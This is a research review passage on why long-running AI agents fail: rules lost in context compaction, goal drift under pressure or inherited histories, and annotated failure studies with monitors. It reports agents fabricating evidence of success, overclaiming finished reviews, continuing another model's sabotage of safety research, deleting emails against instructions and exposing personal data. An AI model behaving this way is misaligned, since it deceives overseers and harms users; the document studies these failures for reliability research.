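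Pinning requires identifying which sentences are rules. Wang, Zhang and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, for this. It reads only the user's messages and adds any rules it finds to a list, which the scaffold then attaches to each summary. In tests with rules inserted into three kinds of long conversation, ordinary summaries kept between 1% and 12% of the rules on average, while the lists contained 90% to 95%. When a model then had to choose between an action that followed the rule and one that broke it, the lists raised compliance from about 54%, barely better than guessing, to between 93% and 96%.

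Compacting earlier may also help. With one set of conversations, the better summarizers kept about 90% of rules when the context was 10,000 tokens long, far more than at 100,000. However, an agent that compacts every 10,000 tokens does so ten times as often as one that compacts every 100,000, and it could lose a rule each time. Wang, Zhang and colleagues measured single compactions, so their results don't show which schedule is safer over a whole run.

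Repeating a rule after compaction helped less than pinning it. In the inbox experiment, a reminder in the user's next message reduced sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. At least one summary had also redescribed the task as deleting unwanted emails, and a reminder leaves that description in place. Gamage recommends repeating prohibitions every few turns to counter dilution, but does not report testing this.

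Pinning also has limits when an agent reads untrusted material, because planted text can sometimes lead it to conclude that a rule no longer applies. In ordinary use, the main uncertainty is how long a restored rule keeps its effect. Chen made the forbidden request right after compaction, while the context was still short. By the next compaction, 100,000 tokens of new text may follow a pinned rule and could dilute it like any other instruction.

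## Experiments on goal drift

Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from the goal it was given. The term covers both the loss of the goal from later contexts and the agent's abandoning it while the instructions that set it are still in context. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) argues that these two failures need different remedies and that a single drift score can't distinguish them. Most experiments on drift keep the goal in context and test whether other content there can lead the agent to depart from it.

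### A trading task with a rival goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated stock portfolio. The system prompt set one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Each quarter, the agent received growth forecasts and a budget, looked up emissions, and bought or sold stocks. This usually took several steps. The fast-growing companies were heavy emitters and the clean ones barely grew, so no purchase was good for both emissions and profit.

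The pressure came from news articles about rival funds that had dropped their environmental rules and prospered and emails from unhappy clients. None of these messages told the agent to change its goal. They worked best when they appealed to its training to be helpful, for example by describing a pension fund that needed higher returns to pay its retirees.

In a second version, called goal switching, the agent had to pursue the opposite goal temporarily. For example, it had to maximise profit until the firm's assets reached $5 billion, then notice this and start reducing emissions. The temporary phase lasted up to 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens.

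Arike and colleagues compared each run with a baseline run that had no pressure and no temporary goal. If φ_b is the share of the available budget that the agent put into stocks serving its assigned goal in the baseline, and φ_e is the share in the test run, the drift score is

max(0, φ_b − φ_e).

An agent that invests 80% of its budget correctly in the baseline and 60% under pressure scores 0.2. The researchers averaged 20 such pairs and counted negative differences as zero, so random variation alone produces a small positive score. A second score, for drift through inaction, measures how many of the wrong stocks the agent still holds at the end compared with the baseline.

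When the prompt simply stated the goal of maximising profit, pressure to cut emissions produced drift scores of 0.5 to 0.6 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, and above 0.9 for the more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. When the goal was to cut emissions and the pressure was to maximise profit, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. These scores probably overstate the effect of pressure, because the baseline runs used a more emphatic prompt with an instruction to ignore the other objective completely. When the test runs also used that prompt, pressure alone caused little drift.

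Goal switching was harder, even with the emphatic prompt. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a temporary phase of 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases never fell short of the baseline in 240 runs, although it sometimes kept stocks it should have sold. Agents generally drifted more through inaction than through action. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, mostly bought the right stocks after the switch but held on to more of the wrong ones as the temporary phase got longer.

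All four models are now obsolete, and Arike and colleagues advised against using the task to compare future models because Claude 3.5 Sonnet already did so well on it. The experiment is still useful for its method and its attempts to find the cause of drift.

### Testing possible causes

One possible cause of drift was the distance between the goal and the current step. To test this, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token, and kept the pressure that followed. Drift was much lower than in the original runs, except in Claude 3.5 Haiku's failure to sell. They also tested whether a large portfolio was harder to manage by clearing the context after the temporary phase but leaving the portfolio unchanged. With the context cleared, a longer temporary phase no longer clearly increased drift.

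The remaining possible explanation was that the agent was copying its own past decisions, since its context contained dozens that favoured the temporary goal. To test this, the researchers replaced the agent's past replies and tool calls with random strings and kept the user's messages. Drift scores rose with the number of random strings in the context. But an agent that copies random strings buys nothing, and the score counts buying nothing as drift. The test therefore shows that agents imitate their earlier turns, but not that they adopt the goal behind those turns. Most of the correlations with drift in the original runs were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

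They also swapped histories between models. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued a run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Sonnet bought some of the wrong stocks when it continued a run by GPT-4o mini. Most of these differences were not significant either, and a large gap between the two models remained.

Imitation would explain why pressure alone did little harm when the prompt was emphatic, because the agent's early choices were right and it kept copying them. After a goal switch, the same copying would keep the agent pursuing the old goal. This resembles self-conditioning, except that the copied actions were correct when the agent took them. An agent can also drift without forgetting its assignment. After a 64-quarter temporary phase, Claude 3.5 Haiku accurately described both phases of its assignment and then wrote that it was now purely maximising performance.

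### Newer models that inherit drift

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading task with GPT-4o mini and seven newer configurations. They scored the agent's portfolio separately each quarter. If A is the amount in stocks that serve the assigned goal, M the amount in stocks that oppose it and B the total budget, drift is

0.5 − 0.5 × (A − M)/B.

The score is 0 when all the money serves the goal, 1 when it all opposes the goal and 0.5 when the agent has invested nothing.

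GPT-4o mini drifted under 30 quarters of direct pressure, while the newer models showed only minor fluctuations. The researchers then had each newer model spend ten quarters continuing a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted from profit towards low emissions. In two further tests, the newer models took over from GPT-4o mini ten quarters after a temporary phase ended. The table shows which newer models consistently returned to the assigned goal.

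| Model | After direct pressure | After a 16-quarter temporary phase | After a 32-quarter temporary phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5-mini | Yes | No | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | No | Yes | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, standard | No | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | No | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard | No | No | No |
| Qwen3-235B | No | No | No |

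The failures varied in severity. After direct pressure, Qwen and the standard version of Gemini generally continued GPT-4o mini's drift, whereas the thinking versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but did not fully act on it. In the test with the 32-quarter phase, most models put new money into profitable stocks but did not sell the low-emission stocks they had inherited. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt required the agent to put its entire budget, including existing investments, towards the goal. This is milder than adopting the rival goal, and the prompt's wording sometimes caused it. GPT-5-mini recovered consistently after direct pressure only when the prompt explicitly included existing investments in the budget.

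The same models had resisted pressure for 30 quarters when working from their own history, so pressure and length alone are unlikely to explain these failures. But every model in the direct-pressure test continued the same GPT-4o mini run, and a different run might have been easier or harder to correct.

A tendency to obey the system prompt did not predict recovery. When a user message directly contradicted the system prompt, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen came next, yet it was among the models most affected by a drifting history. Drift also depended on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients first despite pressure to go by medical need, only Qwen still drifted notably after taking over a pressured run. Menon and colleagues suspect this is because sorting a queue is easier than managing a portfolio.

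Models can also continue harmful behaviour from a history they inherit. For *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had four Claude models do simulated research inside an AI company. None began to sabotage the work. When AISI gave them a history in which another model had already begun sabotaging it, Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. A company that lets one model take over another's unfinished run could therefore get worse behaviour than tests of either model from a fresh start would suggest.

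### Gradual change, sudden switches and imitation

If goal drift is gradual, as the word "drift" suggests, the last steps of a run carry the most risk. If agents instead switch goals after a particular event, such as a persuasive email, a reviewer should check the steps just after that event, wherever it falls in the run. If agents imitate earlier steps in their context, those steps are the cause, and the risk is greatest when the assigned goal changes or a new model takes over.

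A cumulative score can make a sudden switch look gradual. If an agent receives the same budget each quarter, invests it all correctly for ten quarters, and then invests it all in the wrong stocks from then on, its cumulative score falls gradually over the following quarters.

| Quarter | Share invested wrongly that quarter | Share invested wrongly so far |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 0% |
| 11 | 100% | 9% |
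| 15 | 100% | 33% |
| 20 | 100% | 50% |
| 30 | 100% | 67% |

Arike and colleagues plotted a cumulative score, so their rising curves don't establish that the agents changed gradually. Menon and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring each quarter separately. One of their experiments gives the clearest view of individual runs. An agent pursued profit for 15 quarters, and then the researchers rewrote its system prompt to require low emissions, without announcing the change. Over the next ten quarters, agents almost always followed only one of the two goals. The GPT and Gemini models and the thinking version of Claude reliably adopted the new goal, while Qwen and the standard version of Claude consistently kept pursuing profit. "Drift" is a poor description of that failure, because the agents kept behaving as they had before the goal changed.

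*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that violations increase with step number. A coding agent received 12 requests in random order, so the later requests were no harder on average than the earlier ones. In one experiment, its system prompt told it to save time by relying on an earlier login check, while comments in the code gave reasons to check again before every sensitive operation. GPT-5 mini broke the instruction increasingly often, and by the ninth request it did so in every run. A second analysis, in which a language model counted only deliberate violations, showed the same trend.

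As with violations after compaction, even this curve could be made up of sudden switches, because it averages ten runs that may have switched at different requests. Averaging can also hide a run that was wrong from the start. Grok Code Fast 1 has a flat line at 10% because one of its ten runs broke the instruction at every request and the others never did. Later requests also come after the agent has read more comments, so the experiment can't separate the effect of step number from that of accumulated pressure. Saebo and colleagues published the agents' logs, so someone could look for switches in individual runs.

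GPT-5 mini's violations made the code more secure. In general, agents were more likely to break instructions that conflicted with security or privacy than instructions that protected security or privacy. However, Grok Code Fast 1 exposed personal data when comments contained arguments that this would be useful. A drift score therefore measures disobedience, which is not always harmful.

The evidence is mixed on whether agents drift when they have no rival goal. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) found that the odds of an agent following an instruction fell by about 5.6% on average with each further function it wrote. At that rate, compliance would fall from 90% to about 83% after ten more functions, but the actual decline was uneven, and the study did not test its cause. *MTAC-IFBench* (2026) found that compliance with rules in a project's policy files declined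 less over successive turns than compliance with rules in the user's messages.

Some breakdowns are abrupt. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, describes results from Vending-Bench, in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes fell into a "meltdown" loop, from which it rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly linked to the context filling up, so a supervisor could not predict them from context length alone.

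Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, propose that drift levels off. At each turn of a conversation, they measured how much a small model's next-token probabilities differed from those of GPT-4.1, which was also given the user's original goal. The difference stayed within a fairly narrow range over about ten turns, and reminders of the goal generally reduced it. Lower values tended to follow high ones, which Dongre and colleagues interpret as a force pulling the model back. But random noise around a constant level would produce the same pattern. Both models also received the same conversation, so if it caused both to drift, the difference between them might not grow.

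### Goal adherence in runs of a thousand model calls

Recent models can keep to a goal for far longer when nothing competes with it. In *3D GameDev Arena*, Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build 3D browser games from scratch, which took about 1,000 model calls on average and several compactions. They divided each finished build into quarters by number of operations, and language models judged whether a sample of operations from each quarter still served the task. On the largest tasks, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 100% in every quarter. Kimi K3 scored 84.5% in the first quarter and 96.2% in the last, the opposite of what gradual drift would produce. More than half of Kimi K3's overall shortfall on these tasks came from breaking rules about how to work, such as starting to code when told only to plan.

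The reviewers saw only about 8% of operations, so they could easily have missed a brief lapse, and the sample did not include runs that never produced a finished game. The result is good evidence that these agents did not slowly lose track of a large task, but much weaker evidence that they never acted against it.

Bai and colleagues also checked whether agents followed the plan they had made before coding. On the largest tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol's score on this measure fell from 100% in the first quarter to 91.4% in the last, even though all the sampled work still served the goal. Most of the unplanned work was on additions to the task approved after the agent wrote its plan. This work would look like late drift if measured against the original plan. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that evaluators still have no standard way to distinguish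 drift from acceptable adaptation, such as changing priorities when new intelligence arrives. To locate drift in a run, an evaluator therefore has to record every authorised change to the goal and judge each step against the version in force at the time.

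## Annotated failures: when errors begin and when they become visible

Experiments can isolate what makes a step more likely to go wrong, but finding where agents actually go wrong requires reading records of their work. Two studies published in 2026 did this for whole runs and marked the step where each failure began. Both found that failures usually began early, well before they became visible in the record, though this alone does not show that early steps are the most dangerous.

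### How Zhao and colleagues labelled 1,184 failures

In *Failure as a Process* (July 2026), Zhao and colleagues studied seven models on tasks from Terminal-Bench, each in three scaffolds (Terminus2, OpenHands and MiniSWE). The models were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3 Coder 480B, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2 and Devstral 2. About 71% of the runs came from an earlier public release, and they produced the rest under the same settings.

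The benchmark's 240 tasks and the 21 pairs of model and scaffold should have given 5,040 runs, but 1,197 ended abnormally or never finished. Zhao and colleagues excluded those runs and kept only 89 tasks with nearly complete results, which gave 610 successful runs and 1,184 failed ones. Some of the excluded runs timed out. These may have gone wrong late, or gone wrong early and failed to recover, so excluding them could bias the results in either direction.

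Claude Opus 4.6 first drafted labels for each run and listed its evidence. Two people then read the whole run independently, checked the evidence and chose the final labels, settling disagreements by discussion. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was at least 0.94 out of 1 on the positions of the decisive error, lock-in and the first visible sign, and 0.83 on the cause of the error.

Both annotators started from the same draft, so these scores partly measure how readily they accepted it. People who work without a draft agree less. In *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), annotators looked for the original error in much longer runs, and pairs chose exactly the same step only 40.3% of the time.

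Any bias in Claude's drafts could also have shifted the labels. When the automated tool in *TrajAudit* (2026) missed the error that people had marked, it chose a later step 81% of the time. Drafts with that tendency would make failures seem to begin later than they do. But *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* found that some newer models tend to pick too early a step, so the drafts could be biased in either direction.

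### Why the medians cannot be subtracted

The median failed run lasted 27 steps. The median decisive error came at step 7, the median lock-in at about step 12 and the median first visible sign at about step 16. Zhao and colleagues also measured each run's fix window, the number of steps between the decisive error and lock-in in which the agent could still recover. The median window was one step, even though the median decisive error and the median lock-in were about five steps apart. In 39% of failures there was no window, because the run locked in at the decisive error. The window was three steps or more in 44% of failures, and more than ten in 239 runs.

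The numbers differ because the run with the median error is not necessarily the run with the median lock-in. Three invented runs reproduce the published medians.

| | Decisive error | Lock-in | First visible sign | From error to lock-in | From lock-in to sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | step 2 | step 12 | step 14 | 10 steps | 2 steps |
| Run B | step 7 | step 8 | step 16 | 1 step | 8 steps |
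| Run C | step 20 | step 21 | step 30 | 1 step | 9 steps |
| Median | step 7 | step 12 | step 16 | 1 step | 8 steps |

In this example, the median fix window is one step and the median observability lag is eight. Subtracting the medians would instead give five and four.

Zhao and colleagues also subtract one median from another when they write that signs of failure typically appear about ten steps after the decisive error. The result need not be the median delay, and the two medians cover different sets of runs. The median of 16 for signs of failure covers only runs in which a sign appeared, whereas the median of 7 for decisive errors covers all the failures. Dividing medians causes a similar problem. The median step of the decisive error, 7, divided by the median run length, 27, gives 0.26, which need not be the median relative position of the error.

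The run in which an agent built a website outside its repository is an extreme case, with 17 steps between lock-in and the first visible sign. At step 2, the agent ran a command to find a folder named .git and move to the folder containing it. If the search finds nothing, this command leaves the agent in its current folder without reporting an error. A successful move also prints nothing, so the empty output didn't show whether the search had worked.

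The missing error message at step 6 is harder to explain. Git normally prints an error when someone tries to create a branch outside a repository, so the scaffold may have failed to pass the message on. In that case, the lag reflects the scaffold as much as the mistake.

### What caused the decisive errors

Zhao and colleagues sorted the decisive errors by cause. They call a cause epistemic if the agent had access to the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misread it.

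| Group | Cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic (57.9%) | Acting on an unverified assumption | 30.7% |
| | Neglecting a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| | Misreading output | 4.4% |
| | Continuing despite contrary evidence | 4.1% |
| | Acting before a basic check | 3.7% |
| Competence (32.8%) | Lacking knowledge of the subject or a tool | 24.0% |
| | Failing to carry out a reasonable strategy | 8.8% |
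| Environment (9.4%) | An external obstacle | 8.8% |
| | Other | 0.6% |

Epistemic errors were the largest group for every pair of model and scaffold, with shares from 44% to 80%.

In one run, Gemini in the MiniSWE scaffold had to set up a shared folder at /srv/shared. The agent tried to use sudo, a program that runs commands with administrator rights, and got an error that sudo could not be found. It assumed, without checking, that this meant it lacked permission.

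The agent then entered a line that would create the folder without sudo and, only if that worked, use sudo to create a user group. The only error was again that sudo was missing, which implied that the second command had been attempted and the folder now existed. The agent concluded that the folder did not exist and eventually built the shared folder inside its own home folder. Its final check printed a path under /root, the administrator's home, so it had probably had administrator rights all along.

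### How agents responded to signs of trouble

Error signals appeared in 72% of failed runs and 74% of successful ones. Among runs with a signal, agents responded to at least one before it was too late in 92% of the successful runs but only 37% of the failed ones. Zhao and colleagues conclude that recovery depends more on whether the agent acts on a visible error than on whether the error is visible.

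The gap probably overstates this difference. A successful run never locks in, so a response at any step counts. In a failed run, only responses before lock-in count, and the first visible sign often appears after it. The 37% therefore combines agents that ignored a warning with agents that saw none until after lock-in.

Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, while failed attempts took 12. Zhao and colleagues suggest limiting how long an agent may spend on a repair. A five-step limit would be too strict, since many successful recoveries took longer.

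Most agents continued for some time after lock-in. The table shows what they mainly did.

| Main activity after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of all steps after lock-in | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran checks that could not change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Tried to repair the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Gave up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
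| Claimed success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Agents fabricated success in 26% of failed runs, counting those where they spent most of their remaining steps on something else. In 84% of these runs, the fabrication began at or after lock-in, and its median onset was the lock-in step itself. Zhao and colleagues conclude that agents fabricate success in response to a failure they can no longer repair.

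The timing alone doesn't establish this. An agent that fakes a result usually has no reason to keep trying, so in some runs the fabrication itself may have ended the chance of recovery. Both events would then fall at the same step. Either way, a claim of success late in a run needs independent checking.

Newer agents also give misleading accounts of their work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), the Tara Research Team asked agents based on 12 models to review sets of files. In 67.9% of runs the agent did not read every file, and in 80.4% of those it either claimed a complete review or failed to disclose the gap. Failing to disclose a gap is milder than inventing evidence, so this rate is not comparable with the 26%.

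### Catching a failure as it happens

The three labels describe a failure in hindsight. To test whether someone could catch it in time, Zhao and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a monitor, giving it the opening part of a run and asking whether the run had already locked in. They used 2,659 openings from 300 failed and 300 successful runs. In one version of the test, the monitor received only the name of the task, and in the other it also received the main requirements. The table shows its recall, the share of locked-in runs it recognised.

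| Type of error | Task name only | With requirements |
|---|---|---|
| All errors | 18.2% | 28.8% |
| Environment | 38% | 42% |
| Unverified assumption | 15% | 32% |
| Capability gap | 12% | 30% |
| Neglected requirement | 3% | 22% |

The requirements helped most where the agent's behaviour looked sensible until someone compared it with the task. When the monitor raised an alarm, it was right 82% of the time. But it flagged only 3.7% to 8.7% of failures before lock-in, and its median lead time was zero. This is partly because the monitor was asked whether a run had already locked in, not whether it was about to.

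False alarms could also add up in continuous use. The monitor wrongly flagged 2% to 3% of early portions of successful runs. If it checked all 27 steps of a run and each check had an independent 2.5% chance of a false alarm, about half of successful runs would trigger one. The true share would be lower because neighbouring checks cover almost the same text.

Zhao and colleagues also defined the openings as fractions of the lock-in step, which would not be available to a live monitor. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) avoids a similar problem by testing predictors after fixed numbers of turns.

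In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) found even less early warning in 147,002 runs by coding agents. They took pairs of runs on the same task, one successful and one failed, and checked whether a predictor gave the successful run the higher score. After 20,000 tokens, predictors based on counts of the agent's actions did no better than guessing, and neither did a small language model that read part of the text.

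By that point, the agent had already run a test in 88% of the runs in the main collection and edited code in 33%. The action counts reached 54% at 40,000 tokens and 56% at 60,000, when only 23% of the runs were still going. When Srinivasan and colleagues compared runs regardless of task, the counts did better, reaching 61% at 20,000 tokens, but mostly because they indicated which tasks were difficult.

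This result is compatible with early decisive errors. Two agents may run the same commands but draw different conclusions from the output, which a count of commands can't detect. The language model had only 0.6 billion parameters and read at most 4,096 tokens, so a stronger model might find more. But even if the decisive error occurs at step 7, a supervisor can't act on it until they recognise it, which may be much later. The detector in *Strained Coherence* (2026), which looks for suspicious passages in an agent's reasoning, first fired at a median of 84% of the way through the failed runs it flagged.

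### Ninety-five failures of multi-agent systems

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (November 2026) is the other study that traces failures from beginning to end. Wang and colleagues used 95 failed runs by teams of agents, 88 of them from a public collection called Who&When. In 29 of those 88, an orchestrator in a system called Magentic-One directed a web browser, a coding agent and others to answer questions. In the other 59, a manager in a system called CaptainAgent assembled a team of experts for each question.

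A separate instance of Claude read each run in full and filled in a 38-field record. It marked the origin, meaning the earliest fault that led to the final failure, and the symptom, meaning the step where the agents gave the wrong final output or the run ended. It also looked for anything in the run that contradicted the error.

In the Who&When runs, the median error began 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between an error's origin and its visible symptom was 5.5 steps, or 67% of the run. Most of these runs were short. The CaptainAgent runs had a median length of nine steps, so 18% falls around the second step. In 20% of the CaptainAgent runs, the failure began when the manager gave its team a garbled version of the task or a different task. The median gap was longer in the Magentic-One runs, at 18 steps.

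The causes resemble those in the terminal runs. Of all 95 failures, 42% began with a wrong decision made with adequate information, 11% with an agent misreading or dropping something it had observed, and 26% with an agent making something up, such as a fact it had not looked up or a check it had not carried out. Fabrication can therefore start a failure as well as conceal one, although inventing a fact at the start of a run is different from faking success at the end.

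In 68 runs (72%), evidence contradicting the error appeared before the symptom did, and in 32 of these it was already present when the error occurred. Agents acted on it in only 7 runs. In 41 runs, an agent had the evidence in its input and never mentioned it. In 19 others, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. For example, one checker noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

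An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs. Agents often responded to signs of trouble by retrying or replanning, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief, so the loop returned in a different form. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's state from just before the error began would have been enough to correct it in 35 runs. In 56 others, they judged that the fault was in something like the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, and that the restored agent would have repeated it. Nobody reran the agents to test these judgements.

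Some of the failures came from a content filter rather than an agent. Wang and colleagues noticed that many Magentic-One runs ended the same way, so they searched the text of all 184 runs in Who&When. In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs (45%), the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator and stopped the run. In 25 of these, the software running the experiment then printed a final answer that no agent had written. They found no such crashes in the 126 CaptainAgent runs. This is the study's most reliable result because it doesn't depend on Claude's reading of the runs.

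The crashes also affect the measured positions. When a filter stops a run, the run is censored, and its relative positions depend on when the filter happened to intervene. In more than half of the Magentic-One runs that Claude annotated, the software supplied the final answer.

The other results need more caution, because Wang and colleagues report no human check of Claude's records. In tests by Rahman and colleagues, the best model matched the human-labelled first mistake in only 26.8% of long software runs. The closest check compares Claude's records with the human labels in Who&When, which mark a slightly different event. Claude placed the origin of the error within one step of the human label in 66% of the short runs but only 45% of the long ones.

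Wang and colleagues also excluded seven very long records and did not sample at random. Almost none of the sampled runs changed anything outside the agents' own environment, so the study provides little evidence about when an agent's actions begin to cause external harm.

### Whether failures really start early

The median of 7 is not by itself evidence that the opening steps are especially difficult, because a constant chance of error of about 8% per step would also put half of all first errors within the first seven steps of a 27-step run.

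If each step had an 8% chance of a decisive error, about 89% of 27-step runs would fail, but only 66% of the terminal runs did. A constant chance of about 4% per step matches that failure rate and puts the median decisive error around step 10. By this calculation, decisive errors come somewhat earlier than a constant risk predicts.

However, the calculation assumes that the failed runs would have lasted 27 steps even without the error, and they may have been long because they failed. Agents that tried to repair the wrong problem continued for a median of 21 steps after lock-in. If a task takes 18 steps when nothing goes wrong and a failure stretches the run to 27, a constant hazard of about 6% per step gives both the observed failure rate and a median decisive error at step 7.

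How much failure lengthens a run is uncertain, because all the agents in *Beyond Resolution Rates* also took more steps on harder tasks, whether they succeeded or failed. Differences in difficulty between tasks would make the median even earlier, because agents make errors almost at once on the hardest tasks. Zhao and colleagues have released their annotations, so other researchers could estimate the hazard at each step directly.

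Other collections of failures don't show the same early pattern. *TRAJDEBUG* includes 486 failed runs, 400 from customer service and 86 from software engineering. Three people looked for the earliest error responsible for each failure, and these errors often came in the middle of the run or later. The agents first had to question a customer or explore a codebase, and they made these errors when they used what they had learned.

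Zhang and colleagues studied 1,140 failed runs with a median length of 145 steps. The original error came a median of 48 steps before the end, which suggests that many of these runs went wrong well after the start, although subtracting one median from the other doesn't give the median position of the error. More than half of the runs were travel-planning tasks, where agents collect prices and options before committing to an itinerary. The position of the error therefore seems to depend partly on when a task first requires an important decision.

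Replaying a failed run tests where it went wrong without depending on anyone's reading of it. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, researchers restarted a coding agent from many points in each of its failed runs and counted how often it went on to succeed. They defined the decisive step as the one with the largest drop in the chance of success. This took 15,576 restarts for 47 runs.

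The median decisive step came 0.28 of the way through the run, and 0.27 of the way through in 60 runs by a weaker agent. In 35 of the 47 runs, it came no later than the agent's first edit. A median of six steps later, the agent reached a point from which its chance of success stayed below 15%, with 95% confidence. But in 30 runs the chance of success fell over several steps, and no single drop accounted for half of the loss. The exact step is also uncertain, because the method identified the correct one in only 28% of simulations based on the measured data.

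These results could also occur if every step carried the same risk of a fatal error. Given the 44% average success rate on the replayed tasks, half of the fatal errors would then fall in the first 40% of a run of normal length. If failure made runs 40% longer, the median error would come 29% of the way through, which almost exactly matches the replays. The replays therefore support the claim that many coding runs are lost early, but they don't show whether early steps carry more risk.

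Both annotated studies are limited because they used older models. The terminal runs began in May 2025, and pass rates ranged from 19% to 45%. In October 2026, Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 87.64% with the Terminus 2 scaffold, on a different set of tasks. The developers of Terminal-Bench consider many of the older tasks saturated and have released a harder version, 3.0, in which the best models solve about 34% of the tasks. Current models therefore fail mostly on tasks that the 2025 models never attempted.

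Newer models' failures may also begin at different points. In *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a test of agents on long security tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash struggled to reach one checkpoint because it could not work out which protocol to use. For Gemini 3.7, reaching that checkpoint no longer reliably led to finishing the task, so a later stage had become an obstacle. The main agent in the replay experiment, Qwen3.6-27B, is newer than the models in the terminal study and still lost many runs early. But it is a fairly small model, and its tasks came from a benchmark released in 2024.

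## Annotated failures: how one mistake affects later steps

An agent that has just made a mistake is much more likely to get its next step wrong. In the coding and terminal runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, the difference was more than tenfold. One possible explanation is that mistakes cause further mistakes, in which case catching the first would prevent many others. Another is that some tasks are too hard for the agent, so it makes errors throughout the run, and correcting one would do little to prevent the rest.

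### The TRAVERSE runs and their labels

The 2,518 runs come from three domains. In 565 software-engineering runs, agents fixed problems in real code repositories. In 1,851 runs, which Rahman and colleagues call computer use, agents did command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench. In the remaining 102, agents analyzed biological data. The software-engineering and Terminal-Bench runs came from existing collections and used 2025 models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. The researchers produced the biology runs themselves, with eight models.

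Two annotators independently looked for the first mistake in every run, and a third settled disagreements. The first two annotators' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.77 out of 1 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step contained the first one. Only the coding and terminal runs have a label for every step.

TRAVERSE, the public benchmark built from this material, contains 1,423 runs and 44,341 steps. The median first mistake comes at step 7 in computer-use runs and step 14 in software-engineering runs, although the median flawed run is about equally long in both (24 and 23 steps). The early mistakes that Zhao and colleagues found in their terminal study therefore do not carry over to coding. The published counts are not fully consistent. TRAVERSE lists 600 software-engineering runs, but the larger collection behind it lists only 565, so small differences between figures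 deserve little weight.

### How long a spell of errors lasts

Rahman and colleagues calculated the rates in the first two rows of the table from the labels. The other rows follow from those rates if we assume a two-state chain, in which each step is either correct or wrong and the chance of an error depends only on whether the previous step was wrong.

| | Software engineering | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
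| Chance of a wrong step after a correct one | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Chance of a wrong step after a wrong one | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Average length of a spell of errors | 1.7 steps | 2.4 steps |
| Spells lasting five steps or more | 3% | 11% |
| Average number of correct steps between spells | 33 | 19 |
| Long-run share of wrong steps | 4.8% | 11.2% |

If c is the chance that the step after a wrong one is also wrong, a spell of wrong steps lasts exactly k steps with probability c^(k−1)(1 − c), and its average length is 1/(1 − c). For computer use, that is 1/(1 − 0.581), or 2.4 steps. If a is the chance of a wrong step after a correct one, the long-run share of wrong steps is a/(a + 1 − c). The actual shares in the labelled runs, 4.3% and 10.9%, are similar to the formula's results. This doesn't confirm the model, because spells begin about as often as they end in any long record, and that is enough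 to make the figures agree.

In this chain, the effect of a mistake wears off quickly. Five steps after an error in computer use, the chance of a wrong step would be 15%, not far above the long-run rate of 11%. Yet Rahman and colleagues write that an uncorrected first mistake carries through to the end of the run. Both can be true, because annotators judged each step on the evidence the agent had at the time. An agent that builds on an unnoticed mistake can therefore take many correct steps in a row, as the website agent did when it wrote reasonable pages into the wrong folder. The damage can last much longer than the spell of errors.

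Errors cluster less strongly in the reasoning traces that *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) examined for mistakes in tracking a changing state. The error rate was 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one, so the average run of wrong steps would last only 1.1 steps. Errors also became more common as the reasoning got longer, which would cause some clustering even if no error led to another.

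### Hard tasks as a rival explanation

Errors can cluster even when no mistake influences the next step. Suppose that in 19% of computer-use runs, every step has a 58% chance of being wrong, whatever happened before, and that the other 81% of runs contain no errors. A step after an error is then wrong 58% of the time, because errors occur only in the first group of runs. A step after a correct step is wrong 5.3% of the time, because most correct steps belong to the error-free runs. These rates match those in the table.

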